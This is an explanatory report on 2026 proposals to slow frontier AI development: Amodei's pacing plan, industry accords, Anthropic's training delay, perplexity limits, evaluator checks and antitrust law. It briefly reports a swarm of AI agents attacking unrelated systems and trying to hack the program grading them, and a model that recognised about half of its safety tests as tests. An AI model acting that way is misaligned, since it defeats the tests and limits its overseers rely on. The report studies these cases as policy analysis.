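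In July 2026, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. It describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a later slowdown would need, but they didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

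The later a developer pauses alone, the further it may fall behind its rivals. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that pauses for a month today gives its rivals about a month's advantage. If a rival's AI could do all of its research, the rival might fit several months of today's progress into that month. OpenAI says its AI agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If this trend continues, developers will give up less by agreeing to slow down now than later.

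### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

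Amodei appealed to shared losses by urging every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to it. A company that thinks only its rivals are careless enough to lose control of a model will see little danger in racing.

The plan has three steps, which the companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training methods.
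2. **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify the other's compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. That step mainly raises trust, because it doesn't slow anyone down by itself. The second step would limit how fast any member could go, which would reduce the advantage of defecting. The third would reduce everyone's exposure to developers abroad.

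Amodei wants to give companies time to align and safeguard their models, and evaluators time to confirm that they have, without halting training. He thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

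### What the other companies said and signed

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace itself and said OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

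Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker commitment. It would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but a developer could still use those models internally to build better ones, so the danger that prompted Amodei's essay would continue without the public seeing it.

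The heads of the three leading laboratories have publicly agreed that they should coordinate, but agreeing on terms is harder. Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work can proceed without one.

The nearest thing to a joint agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

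The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. President Trump called it "morally binding". The chief executives of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a developer could comply fully without slowing down.

The accord could still help lead to a slowdown. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards and accepted, in text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, that governments may later turn the steps into law. But as of early December 2026, the developers had no binding agreement to slow down.

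### What Anthropic and OpenAI did alone

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had taken several steps without waiting for its rivals. The most prominent was to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text and acquires most of its basic abilities. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

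Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though Amodei expects them to make up only part of the lost time. He also said that Anthropic would extend the delay if its security hadn't improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others are following.

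Anthropic also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the state of the art and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment and security is exempt. Amodei wants a law that would make every leading developer wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, so that AI can't speed up its own development without human control.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve. In its model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, as Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. It is so small because the rest of Anthropic's research goes on. The waiting periods do more, because they recur with each new model:

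| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are the middle values of wide ranges, and the second row generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result isn't an independent check on the group's assumptions. Still, the effect is plausibly modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, while the newest one waits.

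Even the longer wait would therefore fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. But he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits six weeks can lose much of its lead over a rival without greatly delaying when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level.

OpenAI also held back on its own, 80,000 Hours reports, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It used the time to improve security and run more safety tests. OpenAI then released Astra even though outside testers still couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half of the tests as tests.

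These acts show that leading developers can bear some competitive risk. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic still went on to raise $81.3 billion in its share offering, the largest in history. A company in a weaker position, or with less patient investors, might not survive a similar delay.

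### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies have instead made safety commitments that depend on what their competitors do. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI updated its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic's first pledge to slow down, which Tech Trenches criticised in June 2026, applied only if every rival slowed down too.

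With a condition of this kind, OpenAI doesn't have to remain the only company paying for a safeguard, and Anthropic wouldn't have had to let others overtake it. In theory, such conditions can also discourage cheating. In the repeated race game, developers could sustain safety when the risk was high by acting safely at first and then copying each other.

But the two clauses omit the part of that strategy that starts cooperation. If two companies each promise to slow down once the other does, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their promises. They need a shared start date, or one of them has to go first. Anthropic went first with its six-week delay and 14-day wait, neither of which depended on what anyone else did.

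A clause like OpenAI's could also put the public at risk from two dangerous models instead of one, if a company responds to a careless rival by releasing its own dangerous model with weaker safeguards. A company that responds only by moving faster can slow down again later. The threat of weaker safeguards might deter a rival that fears the result, but if the rival cares only about market share, the clause mainly gives other companies permission to be careless too.

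Who decides whether the condition has been met also matters. If OpenAI judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, it will know little about what happens inside the rival and have a commercial interest in the answer. An independent evaluator working in both companies could make the comparison more fairly.

### Limits measured by perplexity

OpenAI has proposed limits on AI capability. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to cross common limits until researchers can understand and monitor AI well enough. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broadened the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

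Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If *q*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, its log-perplexity over *N* tokens is

−(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> log *q*<sub>*i*</sub>

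A perfect predictor would score zero, so lower is better. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to these probabilities (averaged geometrically):

| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37% |
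| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | Below 0.80 | Above 45% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% |

The measure is appealing because it doesn't go out of date. Tests of particular skills stop being useful once models pass them, but better prediction has tended to bring new abilities that nobody tested for. Pachocki also wants to act soon, because he thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining as early as 2027, faster than monitoring and alignment can improve.

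The proposal leaves out most of what an agreement would need, including where the first limit should be and when it should start. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't specify how to measure the safety milestone or who would verify it. Pachocki gives one example of a milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

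Mint's *Explained* lists four weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledged. Developers use different data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. It misses improvements made after pretraining, especially step-by-step reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, so small gains near it might bring large jumps in ability.

The measure can miss much of the progress between models. In OpenAI data discussed by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training and the shift to models that reason, so a limit set at GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of it.

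A developer near the limit would also have a reason to make its model look worse than it is, and could do so easily. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be very capable. A subtler trick would be to change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total prediction error on a passage is 900, spread over 1,000 tokens, for a score of 0.90. If longer tokens cut the passage to 900 tokens and the total error stayed the same, the score would rise to 1.00. An auditor could correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead, but might miss other tricks.

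Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers could keep finding better training methods, without using them, while the limit held. If the limit later lapsed, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump almost to where they would have been without it. Anyone who stole the methods could use them at any time.

They would still adopt the limit if a reasonable third party ran it. They think egregious gaming would probably be discovered, and that developers could add further limits once they had a common standard. This is sensible if everyone treats perplexity as one of several limits. If it were the only limit, it would steer developers towards progress it doesn't measure, such as gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.

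OpenAI's decision to publish the figures may be as valuable as the metric itself. Pachocki admitted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the urgency of agreeing on shared safety measures mattered more.

### What evaluators would have to check

Outsiders currently cannot verify most of what Anthropic has done. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle.

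Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real. The prospectus can't show how much the delay affected Anthropic's research.

Embedded evaluators could find out more. Amodei says they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Each promise would require different evidence:

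| Promise | Evidence an evaluator would need | How a company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining | Dated plans, and records of what each group of chips is running | Split a large run into "small experiments" |
| Wait before using a new model for research | The date training ended, and logs of who used the model and for what | Describe capability research as safety research |
| Stay within a perplexity limit | The pretrained model, its training data and code, and a shared set of test texts | Make the model predict badly in ways it can later undo |
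| Follow safety practices | Monitoring logs, incident reports and conversations with staff | Keep incidents out of the logs |

To check the 14-day wait, for example, an evaluator could note when training finished, look up every internal project that used the model in the next two weeks, and question the researchers about a sample of those projects. The evaluator could settle most cases from the logs. Projects with two purposes would be harder to judge, such as a tool that finds errors in a model's reasoning, which could make the next model both safer and more capable.

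In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers that know one another's capabilities can take greater risks. An evaluator could avoid this problem by telling a rival that a company had kept its promise without revealing how close the company was to its next advance. The evaluator would have to report quickly because, in Fudenberg and Koh's theory, pacing can collapse when cheating stays hidden for too long.

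Anthropic says embedded evaluators have begun working at the company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict what they see. In his November essay, Amodei therefore proposes making the access compulsory.

There may also be too few suitable evaluators. Participants in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed how heavily the idea relies on trust in one organisation, METR, and whether AI researchers should take turns as evaluators, similar to jury duty. If one small non-profit had to watch every leading developer, all of them would depend on its judgment and independence.

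### Developers outside the agreement

A slowdown among American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei takes this risk seriously and says that the leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He proposes combining pacing with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another's.

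ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a US slowdown would leave Chinese companies with less to copy. Chinese developers now benefit from following American ones closely, because they can learn from American models' outputs, copy methods that already work and hire people who know those methods. The analysis puts China about 6 to 7 months behind, but estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow so closely.

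The effect of a slowdown on the American lead over China depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies kept advancing internally but released each model six months later, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the true gap might not change. But this would delay the release of AI without slowing its development. Limits on computing power or automated research would slow development and reduce the American lead, though they probably wouldn't eliminate it.

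This is a good reason to think the United States could slow down for some months without an agreement with China, but it doesn't support a slowdown of several years. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it safely can.

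The chance of such a deal is hard to judge. According to Alberto, Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei's support for chip restrictions makes that accusation easier to believe. Such restrictions reduce the risk to American developers if talks fail, but supporting them gives China less reason to trust those developers. The White House has, however, taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could at least let each government warn the other.

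### Who gains from a slower race

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous but doesn't think Amodei should set the pace. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. A limit on the pace of development can protect whichever company is ahead when it takes effect. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic's products kept appearing on schedule, and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day.

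The objection is a good reason not to let Anthropic write or enforce the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. In Askell and colleagues' terms, an agreement needs shared gains, so a proposal that badly hurt the company making it and brought it no benefit would be unlikely to last. A better test of each rule is its effect on that company's rivals. A waiting period that applied only to models well beyond the current best would restrict the leading developer first and might help those behind it. Expensive audits would burden smaller companies most.

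Some of Amodei's proposals also run against his company's interests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying AI legislation shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, even during internal training, which could stop Anthropic as easily as any other developer.

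Amodei believes that competition can also spread good practice. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so. Safety work would then help a company recruit, even where customers can't see that work. Mowshowitz finds the mechanism interesting but notes that candidates may praise a practice simply to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals also have more reason to copy practices that researchers admire than costly delays that few people can verify. Amodei now says that only legislation will secure wide compliance.

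### Opposition from the White House

The US administration could make a slowdown much easier, but its leaders have shown little interest in one. Trump rejected Amodei's call. On the day of the accord, he said superintelligence would have a winner and a loser, and "probably" no second place. If he is right, *S* is very low and *T* is very high, because a country or company that waits could lose everything to one that doesn't.

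Trump described a race for a single decisive prize, as in Tan's model. But a country gains nothing from winning if it loses control of the system. His remark also assumes that a short delay would let China win, which ChinaTalk's analysis makes doubtful. Altman tried a more personal argument, suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

Amodei responds to government inaction by proposing that developers set standards voluntarily while lawmakers work on legislation. Each company can take some steps without permission or an agreement with competitors, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its perplexity figures or delaying its own training. Each step can make other companies more confident that they won't be alone if they show restraint. A joint limit on speed carries legal risk, because a company that promises its rivals to hold back a product may be breaking the law.

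## What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law protects competition between companies, mainly for the sake of their customers. Rivals who agree to compete less usually leave customers with worse products or higher prices, so courts distrust such agreements even when the reasons sound good. A joint slowdown by AI developers could protect the public from a disaster and still be illegal, because it would keep better models from customers.

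The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Because almost every contract restrains trade a little, the Supreme Court reads the section as banning only unreasonable restraints, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in an analysis of pacing agreements.

### How courts judge an agreement between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only if there is an agreement. A developer may slow down by itself, and several may do so at once if each decides independently, even if each expects the others to follow. This allows the pacing that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm watches its rival and responds without promising anything. Starting is difficult because the easiest way to find out whether rivals would follow is to ask them, and that conversation could lead to an agreement.

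Courts apply one of two tests to agreements between rivals. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers, rig bids or restrict output, are illegal "per se", which means courts condemn them without examining their effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

A joint slowdown by AI developers resembles an agreement to limit output, as when all the bakeries in a town agree to bake less and bread becomes scarce and expensive. The developers could still sell as many subscriptions as before, but customers would get a weaker model than competition would have produced. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint slowdown with a promise to fund safety research together while each company sets its own timetable, which a court would view much more favourably.

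A court might not condemn a pacing agreement outright, because judges usually reserve that treatment for kinds of arrangements they have long experience with, and they have never ruled on one like this. But the developers could still lose under the rule of reason, since the Supreme Court has limited which benefits count in an agreement's favor. In a 1978 case, a society of professional engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Court ruled that companies can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

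This creates a problem for agreements that protect outsiders. Suppose a joint three-month delay would cost subscribers $500 million in lost value and prevent an expected $2 billion of harm to strangers. Society would gain $1.5 billion, but a court that followed the engineers' case strictly would count the $500 million and ignore the $2 billion, an externality that is also missing from the price of AI. Developers would have a better argument if the delay also gave subscribers a more reliable product, since courts can count better quality as a benefit to competition.

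### Four kinds of cooperation

The legal risk depends on how much of each company's own decision-making the agreement replaces. A legal briefing carried by Mondaq places the exchange of technical warnings at the safer end, and agreements about release timing, training investment and the pace of innovation nearer the line. Applied to the main forms of safety cooperation, this gives roughly the following scale:

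| Cooperation | Example | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | One developer warns the others about a trick that makes models write malware | Each company still decides what to build and sell | Low |
| Common tests | Developers measure help with biological weapons in the same way | Buyers can compare models, but a costly test could exclude small rivals | Low to moderate |
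| Common release conditions | Nobody releases a model that fails the test | Rivals jointly decide which products reach customers | Moderate to high |
| An agreed development pace | Everyone waits 60 days before using a new model for research | Rivals jointly limit how fast products improve | High |

How the companies organise the cooperation can raise or lower the legal risk. A common test becomes riskier if developers swap details of unreleased models while designing it, while a release condition becomes safer if an independent body writes it and each developer decides separately whether to adopt it. Mondaq's briefing advises companies to define any collaboration narrowly, keep sensitive commercial information out of it, and check whether it would exclude anyone.

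An example of the last danger comes from the 1980s, when American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product, supposedly because of fire safety. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel makers could be liable under antitrust law.

Embedded evaluators carry little antitrust risk as long as each company admits its own, because, as Holland & Knight notes, this requires no coordination between competitors. The risk grows if the evaluators also tell each company what its rivals are doing. An agreement to pace AI development depends on catching cheating quickly, as a cartel does, so a court may see a system for monitoring rivals as evidence of a cartel. Reporting only whether each company had kept its promise would protect commercial secrets, but the promise could still be illegal.

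### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs are from Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They ask for an injunction and triple damages.

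The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July open letter from AI company employees, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

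Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a waiver from the government. The plaintiffs argue that this shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without a waiver shows intent. The first inference seems weak, because a careful company asks about the law before acting. If courts accepted that inference, they would discourage companies from asking. Lehane's statement is stronger evidence that the companies were talking, but it doesn't establish what they agreed to. Weeks of work on shared tests could be legal. Musk's remark that research was unlikely to slow also fits poorly with a firm agreement to slow it.

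The plaintiffs argue that "competitors" may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case, so their legal theory looks stronger than their evidence of an agreement. They would also have to prove that subscribers got less than they otherwise would have.

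SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and move it to private arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to let the company separate its part of the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the companies made an agreement or whether any agreement was illegal.

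Other plaintiffs want the companies to slow down more. In November, nonprofit groups sued the same four developers and Meta under California's law on unfair business practices, asking a court to stop them from developing more advanced models. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* also reports that Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. A developer could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by slowing down independently or under a court order, but not by a private deal with its rivals.

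### Ways to get legal protection

A company can describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The answer, called a business review letter, gives some reassurance but does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. Ordinary reviews can take months, and a lead in AI may last only a few months. The antitrust agencies can be faster. In 2020, they aimed to answer requests about the COVID-19 pandemic within seven days of receiving the necessary information.

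The agencies can also publish guidance for all companies. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust enforcement, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law. They meant technical details, such as an attack's signature or a defence against it, not prices, output or business plans. The same reasoning could easily cover a warning about a new way to misuse AI models, but it doesn't extend well to a common release date, which is a business plan.

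In 2015, Congress exempted companies from antitrust liability for exchanging information about cybersecurity threats. The exemption is a useful precedent for a narrow AI exemption because it protected one kind of exchange without letting companies fix prices or divide up a market.

Companies that want to do safety research together can already use the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under the act, courts must judge qualifying joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government in time, anyone who sues over the venture can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages. Holland & Knight calls this partial protection. The act would suit a jointly funded laboratory for interpretability research, but it generally doesn't cover members' promises to restrict their other research, which are the main purpose of a pacing agreement.

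Only Congress could fully protect an agreement among developers on the pace of AI development from lawsuits under federal antitrust law. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill. This was probably the proposal by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. The value of any exemption would depend on whether it covered limits on development or only conversations about safety.

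A government can avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limits itself. If a law requires every developer to wait 60 days, companies that obey it haven't made an agreement with each other. A law would also bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and lawmakers can consider harm to outsiders that an antitrust court would ignore. Rivals may generally lobby for such a law together. But official encouragement of a private agreement doesn't make it legal. In a 1940 case, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices, and the Supreme Court held that officials' approval gave the companies no immunity. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it probably wouldn't protect a pacing agreement either.

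Legislation could take a long time. Proposals in Congress range from the FRONTIER Act's audits to a permanent ban on superintelligence, but House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wants the government to mediate the developers' talks, or at least enable them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", though he doesn't think it has to join them. He says some of the coordination that would slow the race most is legally difficult. Altman says OpenAI can start giving the public confidence in its safety without an exemption or new legislation, though he would welcome consistent federal requirements.

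Both men may be right, because they seem to be discussing different things. OpenAI can admit evaluators, publish test results and report new threats under existing law. A shared limit on development is much harder to defend. A waiver for one from the Justice Department or the FTC would be only a promise not to prosecute. According to Mondaq's briefing, an agency can interpret an existing exemption but can't create one, so subscribers could still sue.

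Current and former enforcers mostly oppose an exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that combining regulation with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the largest companies could use it to keep challengers out. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thinks existing law can deal with dangerous products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes the current rules leave enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. In September, the department was reportedly considering new guidance.

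Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, argues that AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety anyway. The second argument is convincing when companies share threat information or use common tests. The first is less convincing, because a developer racing its rivals may be unable to put as much effort into safety as it would if they all did the same. That argument is strongest for faults that customers notice.

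Some smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, because the companies could use it to stifle competition.

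In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from antitrust experts across the political spectrum. The Chamber is a business lobby and didn't name the experts or publish a count, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a poll. Most respondents opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed agency guidance. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it when technology changes, whereas an outdated law may stay in force for years.

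That respondent also warned against letting the agencies offset harm to competition with other social benefits, arguing that the agencies have no expertise in measuring those benefits and that companies could then defend a restraint with whatever cause was popular at the time. A different expert thought developers had already shown that their incentives don't keep the public safe, and so wanted regulation in advance. At least one expert was open to a formal antitrust exemption for explicit coordination.

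The experts' objections are good reasons not to let developers set a common pace in private, but a common pace is still needed if racing is as dangerous as Amodei believes. Guidance would be enough for the two safer kinds of cooperation. Legislation is the better way to limit the pace, because a public body would choose the limit and could protect smaller companies from rules written to exclude them.

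### European competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's main rule on agreements between companies, explicitly covers agreements that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission applied it to German car makers that had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. Pacing would hold back a technology that might endanger the public rather than one that protects it, but the case leaves little doubt that companies can break European law by agreeing to innovate less.

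European law also has a written exception for agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In its 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements, the Commission accepts that benefits to society can count if the customers who bear the cost are largely among those who benefit. AI developers could argue that a catastrophe would hurt their customers along with everyone else. They would have a somewhat better argument than in an American court, but they would have to prove that nothing less restrictive would work. If their defense fails, the Commission can fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

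### How legal risk affects the incentive to cooperate

The possible damages in a case like Buist are large, but the leading developers could probably bear them. Suppose 20 million American subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made the service worth 5% less for six months. Each subscriber loses $6, so the total loss is $120 million, which antitrust law triples to $360 million. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount, including the losses of its rivals' customers, so joining an agreement is riskier for a small developer than for a large one. Executives also have personal reasons to be cautious, since a deliberate cartel is a crime in the United States, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge anyone over a publicly announced safety agreement, but a company's lawyers may still advise against signing one.

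Even a modest legal cost can matter when trust is low. In the earlier stag hunt, each developer gets 4 if both are careful, 3 if it alone is careless, 2 if both are careless, and 0 if it alone is careful. Suppose the developers can be careful together only by making an agreement, and the agreement has an expected legal cost of *k* for each. Mutual care is then worth 4 − *k*, and a developer should cooperate only if the probability *p* that its rival will do so satisfies

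*p* > 2/(3 − *k*)

Legal risk can undo an agreement that would otherwise need only trust. A legal cost of 0.5 raises the threshold from two thirds to 80%. At a cost of 1, a developer that is certain its rival will be careful is no better off being careful than careless. Above 1, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer does better by being careless even when its rival is careful.

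Antitrust law also makes it harder for developers to trust each other, because their lawyers will tell them not to discuss future releases or training plans with rivals. Companies may respond by cooperating only where the legal risk is low, such as by sharing information about threats, which does little to slow a race. A company that never wanted to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse.

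Legal risk has some useful effects. It discourages developers from using safety as a cover for raising prices or excluding rivals, and it encourages them to act alone, as Anthropic did when it delayed training, or to ask for public rules. But a company that acts alone can't keep giving up its lead forever. Clear guidance would help developers share warnings and tests with less fear of a lawsuit, and a law that set the pace would let them slow down without having to trust one another or reach an agreement.
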